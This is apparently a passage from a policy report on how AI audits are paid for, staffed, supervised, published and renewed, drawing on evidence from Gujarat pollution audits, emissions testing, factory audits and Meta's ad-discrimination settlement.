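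The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violators, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants improved most. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten. An AI audit law with weak penalties might produce more honest reports but little change in the AI systems.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant under the new rules received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately.

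Two comparisons, neither randomised, suggest that checks and rewards mattered in addition to random assignment. When the accuracy bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations after falling for a year. Audit firms whose work the colleges had recently checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depend on each other. Raising the fee without checking auditors' work does little if a plant can pay the auditor secretly. If the work is checked but plants still choose whom to hire, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Randomly assigned auditors can't afford to take the measurements if the fee is too low. If Duflo and colleagues are right, a government that adopted only the cheapest part might gain very little.

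Gujarat adopted most of the reform. In 2012 the regulator approved random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant. Plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed, so they cannot use the money to influence the auditor.

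India's national rules, issued in August 2025 (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025), adopt less of the package. They require random assignment and bar auditors from accepting gifts, having financial interests in the plant or reviewing their own earlier work, but they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. The rules also refer to audits that a project's owner assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Auditors have the right to enter a site and take samples only if a government body assigned the work, so an auditor hired by the owner would presumably need the owner's permission.

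It is uncertain how well the results would apply to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, and it could also repeat an auditor's tests of a model if the developer had kept the same version, filters and tools. But a second measurement can't settle whether a safety officer has enough authority, so a dishonest conclusion on that question would be much harder to catch.

### Emissions tests, factory audits and consulting work

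Competition can make the problem worse. New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price of the test, so garages cannot compete on price. Drivers want to pass, and a satisfied driver may later spend thousands of dollars on repairs at the same garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more rivals within 0.2 miles passed a larger share of cars.

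Several patterns suggest that competition made garages more lenient, although garages were not randomly placed and neighbourhoods with many of them could have had cleaner cars. Garages that tested only company fleets, and so did not compete for passing customers, did not pass more cars when they had more rivals nearby. The effect of competition was clear for cars built before 2001, for which the rules made the test easier to manipulate, and almost absent for newer cars. New garages responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did.

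The effect was small, about a quarter of a percentage point per rival for the older cars. Most of the leniency may come from the payment arrangement itself, which existed even where garages had no rivals. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that 20 to 50 percent of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

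Large clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, and sometimes the supplier pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 of these audits in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the team was all male.

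Unlike the Gujarat researchers, Short and colleagues had no second measurement of conditions. A supplier that pays for its own audit may be better run, and a factory may have fixed its faults before an auditor returns. Still, a missed violation can be deadly. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

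Most of the evidence suggests that selling other services to a client can compromise the work of auditors and other outside experts. Raji and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Causholli and others, which found that financial auditors did worse work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later. A 2009 study by Murphy and Sandino found that pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also sold the executives other services. But another study found that the prospect of other work did not affect the quality of independent experts' reports on takeovers, though it might lower their fees.

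For AI, the obvious rule is to bar a firm from auditing a developer while selling it other services, including help writing the safety framework that the audit will test. The rule should also cover work promised for later, since Causholli's finding concerned future sales. A harder case is an evaluator that audits a developer and also wants to do joint research with it.

### Whether auditors should rotate

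Rotating auditors limits friendships between them and a company's staff. Short and colleagues suggest it may also help because people tend to look for what they found last time. But if a new team needs three weeks to understand a developer's systems, that takes up more than a quarter of an 11-week audit.

American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to rotate. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of auditors, which Congress did not adopt. Raji and colleagues describe the evidence on rotation as mixed. One study of audit partners found few benefits overall, but companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a new partner took over. This suggests the new partner noticed errors the old one had missed. In food safety, frequent contact can make inspectors more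 expert, but also more open to pressure and bribes.

Gujarat's old rules show the risk of relying only on rotating auditors. Audit firms had to leave a plant after three years, but the plant chose the next firm, so a reputation for leniency still helped auditors win work.

An AI auditor could replace part of its team each year, which would preserve knowledge of the company and still bring in people with no ties to the company's staff. Protecting the auditor from early dismissal may matter as much. X replaced the only auditor that had criticised its handling of systemic risk, and a fixed three-year appointment would have prevented this. The auditor might still soften its last report in the hope of a second term, so the appointment should not be renewable.

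### Five ways to pay for AI audits

The five models below differ in who controls the auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues want people to urgently explore alternatives to having the auditee pay, but none of the five models has been field-tested in AI.

| Model | Who picks the auditor | Who bears the cost | What could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund or a regulator | All developers, through a levy | Large contributors gain control of the fund |
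| Assignment by a regulator at a set fee | The regulator, perhaps at random | The audited developer | The fee is too low, or too few auditors qualify |
| Payment by insurers or customers | The insurer or customer | Insurers or customers at first, then probably developers through premiums or prices | The payer ignores harm to other people |
| Public inspectors | The government | Taxpayers or licence fees | Too few skilled staff; political pressure |
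| Payment by the auditee with safeguards | The developer | The developer | The developer shops for a lenient auditor |

A pooled fund breaks the link between a company's payment and its audit result. Suppose ten developers have combined revenue of $100 billion and their audits cost $20 million a year. A levy of 0.02 percent of revenue would cover the bill. A developer with revenue of $500 million would pay $100,000, and one with $40 billion would pay $8 million, or 40 percent of the fund's income. The larger developer might then expect a say in how the fund spent its money. Parliament or Congress could prevent this by setting the levy in law and keeping developers off the fund's board.

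The Gujarat experiment paid auditors from a central pool raised for the study, so it did not test whether companies would accept a levy. Gujarat's current system assigns auditors and fixes their fee, which avoids the need for a fund. The fee has to reflect the work, which varies a great deal for AI. A flat fee that suited a small developer with one model would pay for only a superficial audit of a company with dozens, so a cautious regulator might base the fee on the number of models or the assurance level.

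Random assignment is also harder with few auditors. The Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, the developer could offer consulting work to all three and be sure of influencing whichever one it was assigned. Some firms might also lack a skill the audit needs, such as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors to fill such gaps. A regulator could then assign the lead auditor, who would hire the specialists.

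Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, because they pay for the accidents they cover. But a policy that covers losses up to $100 million gives the insurer no financial interest in whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurers may also decline to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' pending requests about AI exclusions, and to require explicit cover for AI risks in government contracts.

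Customers want a product that works, but each would prefer another customer to pay for the audit. A large buyer such as a defence ministry could afford one, and Brundage and colleagues favour audit requirements in public procurement. Credit ratings give some evidence on who should pay. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

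Public inspectors do not need to win clients, but they can still fail. Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed ineffective, and the state's regulator is responsible for about 20,000 plants. An AI inspectorate would also have to compete with developers' salaries.

If the audited company pays, no new institution is needed, and auditing can grow as fast as companies hire auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for this arrangement, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors. These safeguards are sensible, but Gujarat's old system had sensible rules too. Its auditors could lose their certification for false reports, but very few people checked the reports.

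For frontier developers, the best supported of the five options seems to be for a regulator to assign an auditor from a vetted list, at a fee the developer must pay. There are few enough of these developers for a regulator to handle each appointment. For the thousands of smaller systems, such as hiring tools, assigning every auditor would be a large administrative task. It may be more practical there to let companies choose their auditors and have someone repeat a random sample of the audits, but only if the penalties for false reports are large.

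### Accreditation and licensing

Accreditation and licensing both control who can audit. An accreditation body assesses whether an organisation is competent and impartial, but unaccredited organisations can usually still sell their services. A licence is legal permission to audit, and the state can take it away. A law can make accreditation close to a licence by accepting only audits from accredited firms.

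A company can seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A certification body audits the company and issues the certificate. An accreditation body checks the certification body against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard that adds requirements for those that certify AI management. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for certification under ISO/IEC 42001.

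Such a certificate is evidence that a company has assigned responsibilities and has a process for assessing risks. It does not show that a particular model is safe, and a body accredited to issue it may have no staff who can test a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a separate accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities.

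India's environmental rules are closer to licensing. Individuals qualify as auditors through an examination or, for a limited time, through their experience, and then register for five years. A designated agency monitors them and keeps a public register, and the government can bar them for falsifying or concealing data.

Studies of factory audits support requiring training, since less trained teams reported fewer violations. But entry rules test auditors' skills, and the Gujarat auditors who reported false readings were qualified engineers and scientists. The same audit firms did better work when their incentives changed. Strict entry rules also reduce the number of auditors, which makes it harder to assign them and may raise fees.

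### Inspecting the auditors

A supervisor can influence what auditors do after they qualify. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises American financial auditors. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found that auditors the board could inspect produced better audits than those it could not, who typically audited foreign companies. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the finding fits the evidence from Gujarat's rechecks.

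Raji and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest body. It could decide whether auditors must rotate, ban them from selling other services to auditees and discipline those who break the rules. Brundage and colleagues favour a non-profit "auditor of auditors", partly so that it could keep up with the private sector. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Government approval would distinguish it from the standards organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

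The board would need to re-examine enough audits to deter false reports. If it re-examined one audit in five and recognised a false conclusion half the time, it would have a 10 percent chance of catching a false report, just enough to deter one in the earlier example. With ten frontier audits a year, it would re-examine only two, so the cost would be modest. But each time, the developer would have to give a second team the same access as the first.

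A shortage of auditors could also weaken the board. If only three firms could audit frontier developers, the board might hesitate to close one because the other two would have 50% more work each. It could more credibly threaten to suspend an individual partner or make a firm repeat an audit at its own expense.

### How many auditors there are

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives the most detailed figures for a national market in "AI assurance", a broad term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. More than 524 companies were active in the British market. They employed about 12,500 people and contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The government thinks this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption disappear.

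These figures overstate the supply of independent auditors. The roadmap describes third-party providers as a relatively small part of the market, and many assurance staff probably could not examine a frontier model. The specialist organisations that evaluate such models employ only a few hundred people for that work.

How serious the shortage is depends on what needs auditing. FTI's audit of X took a team of ten about six months, or five person-years. At that rate, auditing ten frontier developers every year would take about 50 person-years annually, which a few hundred specialists could provide if they gave up some of their other work. Auditing 3,000 smaller systems at one person-month each would take 250 person-years. Waiting periods for former employees of developers would reduce the supply further, because many people with the right skills have worked for a developer.

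Training is also underdeveloped. An auditor may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and the industry that uses the system. Research for the roadmap found no clear and accessible route into the work, and firms rely on training their own staff. Certificates exist, but their quality is hard to judge, and UKAS had accredited none of the organisations issuing them.

To improve audit quality, the UK government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying audit methods and accrediting firms. It decided to start with individuals. Certifying methods now might imply a consensus that does not exist, and could make it harder to change a method as knowledge improves. Certification can also be slow. The process for cybersecurity products takes six months to a year on average and has deterred many firms. There are too few standards against which to accredit firms.

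A consortium is therefore to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information auditors need from companies. A register or certificate for professionals could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

Starting with skills is reasonable while methods are changing so quickly. But the roadmap does not address who should choose or pay the auditor, and a voluntary code gives auditors little protection from pressure by a client who can hire someone else. If the market grows many times over before the payment rules are settled, many more firms will have an interest in keeping the present arrangement.

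### Competing private verifiers

Some proposals would make competition central to the system. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to meet them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that missed the targets. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a related idea, the independent verification organisations that California's SB 813 provides for.

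Private regulators could hire technical staff at market salaries and change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. They would compete to find cheaper ways of reaching the same outcome, and companies would bear the cost. A government that cannot specify the right tests for a new model might still be able to say how much harm it will tolerate.

The fear is a race to the bottom, in which companies choose the most lenient verifier and other verifiers have to become as lenient to compete. New York's vehicle emissions testing is a close parallel. The state set the standard, licensed private garages to do the tests and could suspend them, yet garages with more competitors were more lenient. Bennett and colleagues also cite a study which found that credit ratings rose and became less accurate after a third agency entered the market.

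But competition had little effect on the tests of newer cars, which were harder to manipulate. This suggests that private verifiers can compete safely where someone else can check the outcome. For a hiring tool, a government could collect selection rates directly from employers and compare them with what the verifier reported. If the figures differed, it could withdraw the verifier's licence.

When catastrophes are rare, a verifier's track record reveals very little about how well it controls risk. Suppose a strict verifier keeps the total chance of a disaster among its clients to 0.5 percent a year, while a lenient one allows 1 percent. Over ten years, the strict verifier has a 95 percent chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90 percent chance. A government that judged them by results would usually see no difference, despite the doubled risk. It would have to inspect the verifiers'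 work instead, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

Verifiers could also compete on accuracy rather than for clients. In the second year of the Gujarat study, auditors did not choose their plants, and the most accurate half earned 50 percent more per audit than the least accurate quarter. An AI regulator could assign audits in the same way and give more of them to verifiers whose findings were confirmed by a second team. Companies would lose the choice of verifier that Hadfield and Clark want them to have, but verifiers would still have a reason to develop better methods.

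## Publishing results and deciding when to audit again

An auditor's findings can guide later audits only if other people learn of them. If the same fault turns up in several products, the whole industry may need a standard. Raji and colleagues cite IEEE P7013, a technical standard for facial analysis software that draws directly on the Gender Shades audit. A company that has promised to fix a fault needs a second audit, and a question that one auditor left out can become the main question for the next.

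### Repeated audits of Facebook's advertising

Outsiders have examined Facebook's housing and job advertisements for about a decade. Complaints about discrimination date from 2016, according to Reuters (2022). The first complaints were that advertisers could use demographic traits to choose who was eligible to see an ad. Platforms responded by limiting the targeting options for housing, job and credit ads, as *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) recounts.

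But Facebook's software still chose which eligible users would see each ad. To test this step, researchers at Northeastern University and the non-profit Upturn bought ads for different jobs and targeted them identically. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta* (Brody, 2025), a Brookings Institution commentary, reports that the ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75 percent Black.

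After Facebook settled a dispute with the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019, some of the same researchers audited the company's tools for finding users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. They found that demographic bias persisted. Raji and colleagues credit repeated audits with revealing that Facebook continued to discriminate in job and housing ads after saying it would stop.

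In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing ads, and the two sides settled. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid the maximum penalty of $115,054. It also stopped using one of its audience-finding tools for housing ads and built a system to reduce disparities in who sees them, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

### What the 2022 settlement measured

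The new system compares each group's share of an ad's views with the share it would be expected to have. The expected share is the group's portion of all the ads that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. The settlement calls the gap "variance", though it is not the variance of ordinary statistics:

variance = ½ × Σ |*e* − *d*|

Here *e* is a group's expected share, *d* is its actual share, and the sum covers all groups. If men and women should each receive half of the views but men receive 40 percent and women 60 percent, the variance is 10 percent. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta had to keep the variance within 10 percent for 91.7 percent of ads when measured by sex and for 81 percent when measured by estimated race.

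Meta proposed and paid the outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse verified that Meta had met the targets from May to August 2024. But Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Guidehouse only repeated the calculations on totals that Meta supplied. It could not inspect Meta's internal data and did not run test ads.

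Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the targets. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance if the expected shares were equal. The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. Using data on political ads, they estimated that Meta could meet the 81 percent target while leaving the largest 19 percent of ads, which account for 79 percent of all views, uncorrected, though they do not show that Meta did this.

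They then ran 36 pairs of ads, with the new system switched on for one ad in each pair. Labelling an ad as housing switches the system on. Meta requires that label on real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things, such as golf and insurance, which they could run with or without it. In all 18 pairs that tested variance by race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. The researchers had to estimate the expected shares from the corrected ads, which makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. On average, the corrected ads reached about 10 percent fewer people and cost about 12 percent more per person reached.

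Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it has no binding targets. Imana and colleagues tested this with an ad for a hair product. When they labelled it as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent with no label. The test used a single ad shown to three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version did much less than the housing version.

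### Where the Facebook case stands

The settlement did not cover education, so researchers audited education ads next. The 2024 audit found that Meta showed for-profit colleges' ads disproportionately to Black users and public colleges' ads disproportionately to white users. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in February 2025. In July a court in Washington, D.C., refused to dismiss the case, though it has not decided whether the allegations are true. Brody, who used to lead the legal team that developed the case, calls it the first to challenge Meta over discrimination in education ads.

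European bodies have reached similar conclusions about job ads. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it, as Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. France's rights watchdog found indirect sex discrimination that October, but Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

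The Department of Justice had said that court oversight of the housing settlement would last until 27 June 2026. The reviewer's last report on the department's case page covers the period to August 2024, and in January 2026 the department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025) was still dated January 2025. Readers could not tell from these pages whether Meta had kept meeting the targets.

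The audits also don't show whether delivery has become fairer over the decade, because the researchers used different ads, audiences and measures. An auditor could run the same 20 ads every year to measure the trend, and add new ones to look for other problems.

### Whether publishing results improves behaviour

Publishing an audit gives a company a reason to improve, but also to press for a better result. Restaurant inspections seem to show both effects. Raji and colleagues cite a study of food businesses in Berlin which found that compulsory disclosure of inspection results increased compliance with safety rules. But the study of restaurant inspection mentioned earlier, which covered ten jurisdictions, found grade inflation, inconsistent grading and a drain on inspectors' time.

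These findings are compatible, since some restaurants may clean their kitchens while others argue with the inspector. A single grade probably leads to more arguing, because one disputed point can keep a restaurant from getting an A. An AI auditor could reduce this incentive to argue by publishing separate findings without an overall grade.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. The analysis that found gaps in PricewaterhouseCoopers' factory audits also found that confidentiality prevented researchers and campaign groups from checking the audits and limited how much the audits could improve factory conditions. It did not compare these audits with similar public ones, so it cannot show how much publication would have helped.

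Publication may also improve auditors' work. In another study cited by Raji and colleagues, auditors who had won public recognition for accuracy produced more accurate audits than others, especially when they had conflicts of interest. They may have been better auditors to begin with, but the risk of losing a good reputation may also have encouraged them to be accurate.

### Partial disclosure and a register of audits

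Some regulators publish only part of what they know. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does not publish certain defects it finds at an audit firm if the firm fixes them within 12 months. After the Food and Drug Administration decides whether to approve a high-risk medical device, it releases a summary of the evidence on safety and effectiveness that leaves out confidential details.

The board's rule rewards repairs, and it would suit a weakness in an AI model's safeguards that criminals could exploit if they read about it. But twelve months is too long for AI, since a developer may have replaced the model by then. The rule also doesn't suit harm that has already happened. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected 500 people, they need to know even if the vendor has since fixed the tool, because some of them may want to apply again or sue.

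Raji and colleagues propose a register of all audit reports, with summaries open to the public or to vetted applicants. A vendor could then no longer make readers sign a non-disclosure agreement, as HireVue did, or edit the findings before publication. Regulators could search the register for faults that recur across vendors. Illinois will require developers to publish a summary and a redacted report, but a register that received reports directly from auditors would depend less on the developer.

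A useful register entry would name the auditor and the version examined, list what the audit left out, and show which faults remain unresolved. The register could also record each audit when it begins, so that readers would know it had started even if the company cancelled it because it was going badly.

### Why an audit's conclusion expires

Even an accurate entry goes out of date when the developer retrains the model or changes its filters, or when customers start using the model for something new. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

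A simple calculation shows how quickly an audit can lose its value. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious fault, and an audit that detects half of such faults finds nothing. The chance of a fault falls to

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) = 5.3 percent

Suppose each update has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, and no update removes one. After five updates, the chance that the system has a serious fault is 1 − 0.947 × 0.99⁵, or 9.9 percent, almost what it was before the audit. A company that updates its system every month would lose nearly all of the audit's benefit in five months.

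Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lose its validity automatically if an important one stops being true. They would also match the timing of reviews to how fast things change:

- Periodic deep reviews would cover slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture.
- A major change, such as a new release or a serious incident, would trigger a review of whatever it affects.
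- Automated monitoring would watch things that can change daily, such as a model's responses through its programming interface and the settings of the software around it.

If the developer decides which changes are major enough to require a new audit, it could split one large update into ten small ones and avoid review. An auditor could prevent this by comparing the current system with the version it last audited, instead of with the previous version.

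### One update to a hospital's triage model

The hospital audit described earlier shows how this could work. The auditor examined version 4.2 of a model that flags emergency patients likely to need intensive care, and confirmed by observation that the recorded waiting times were accurate. In October the vendor installs version 4.3. The vendor has retrained the model on records up to June, and the software now recalculates a patient's score whenever a nurse enters a new reading.

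| Finding from the first audit | Status after the update | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model flagged 91% of patients who needed intensive care and 10% of the others | Expired, because the model has changed | Run version 4.3 on records from after June |
| The model missed 36 patients because nurses entered readings after it had calculated the score | Possibly fixed | Feed in each patient's readings in the order nurses entered them |
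| Staff had stopped hurrying because most flags were false alarms | Probably still true at first | Watch several shifts once staff are used to the new version |
| 72% of patients who needed intensive care saw a doctor within ten minutes | True of January to June, but no longer a guide to current waits | Calculate the figure again from new records |
| The recorded waiting times were accurate | Still valid if the hospital records them in the same way | Confirm that the recording system is unchanged |

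The auditor needs records from after June because the vendor may have trained version 4.3 on the earlier ones, and testing on those would make the model look better than it is. Suppose 10,000 patients arrived from July to September and 200 of them needed intensive care. Version 4.3 flags 186 of the 200 (93 percent) and 588 of the other 9,800 (6 percent).

The 93 percent figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the auditor cannot yet say that version 4.3 catches more patients than version 4.2 did. Running both versions on the same new records would give a fairer comparison. The drop in false alarms is clearer, but about three in four flags would still be false, compared with more than five in six before. Staff might therefore keep ignoring the flags, and rerunning the test would not show whether they do.

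The first audit left out privacy and security, so it has no findings on either that could remain valid or become outdated. If version 4.3 sends patient records to the vendor's servers and version 4.2 did not, the auditor should add privacy to the scope.

### Cost, secrets and false reassurance

Repeated audits are expensive. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that American public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules passed after Enron, and they accept that broad AI audits could burden start-ups. Retesting only what an update affects would reduce the cost. At the hospital, the rerun might take two days, while watching shifts could take weeks, so the auditor could do the rerun after every update and watch shifts once a year.

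Automated monitoring also creates work. If a monitor checks 50 measures a day and each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, someone will have to investigate about 180 false alarms a year. Requiring a measure to be abnormal two days in a row would cut this to about two a year, if false alarms on different days are independent, but the monitor would detect real problems a day later.

Companies may also worry that their secrets will leak, especially if an auditor has a permanent connection to their systems. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. Monitoring could reveal even less if software on the company's own computers reported only whether each assumption still holds, but the auditor would first have to check that nobody could tamper with the software.

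The hardest objection to answer is that published audits can make people feel safer than they are. Guidehouse's review of Meta's compliance covered only housing ads and did not measure how many people saw them, but someone who read that Guidehouse had verified Meta's compliance could easily conclude that Facebook's ads no longer discriminated. Listing an audit's exclusions beside its conclusion would help careful readers, but many people will see only a badge on a company's website. The register could supply that badge and change it to "expired" when the company replaces the version the auditor tested.
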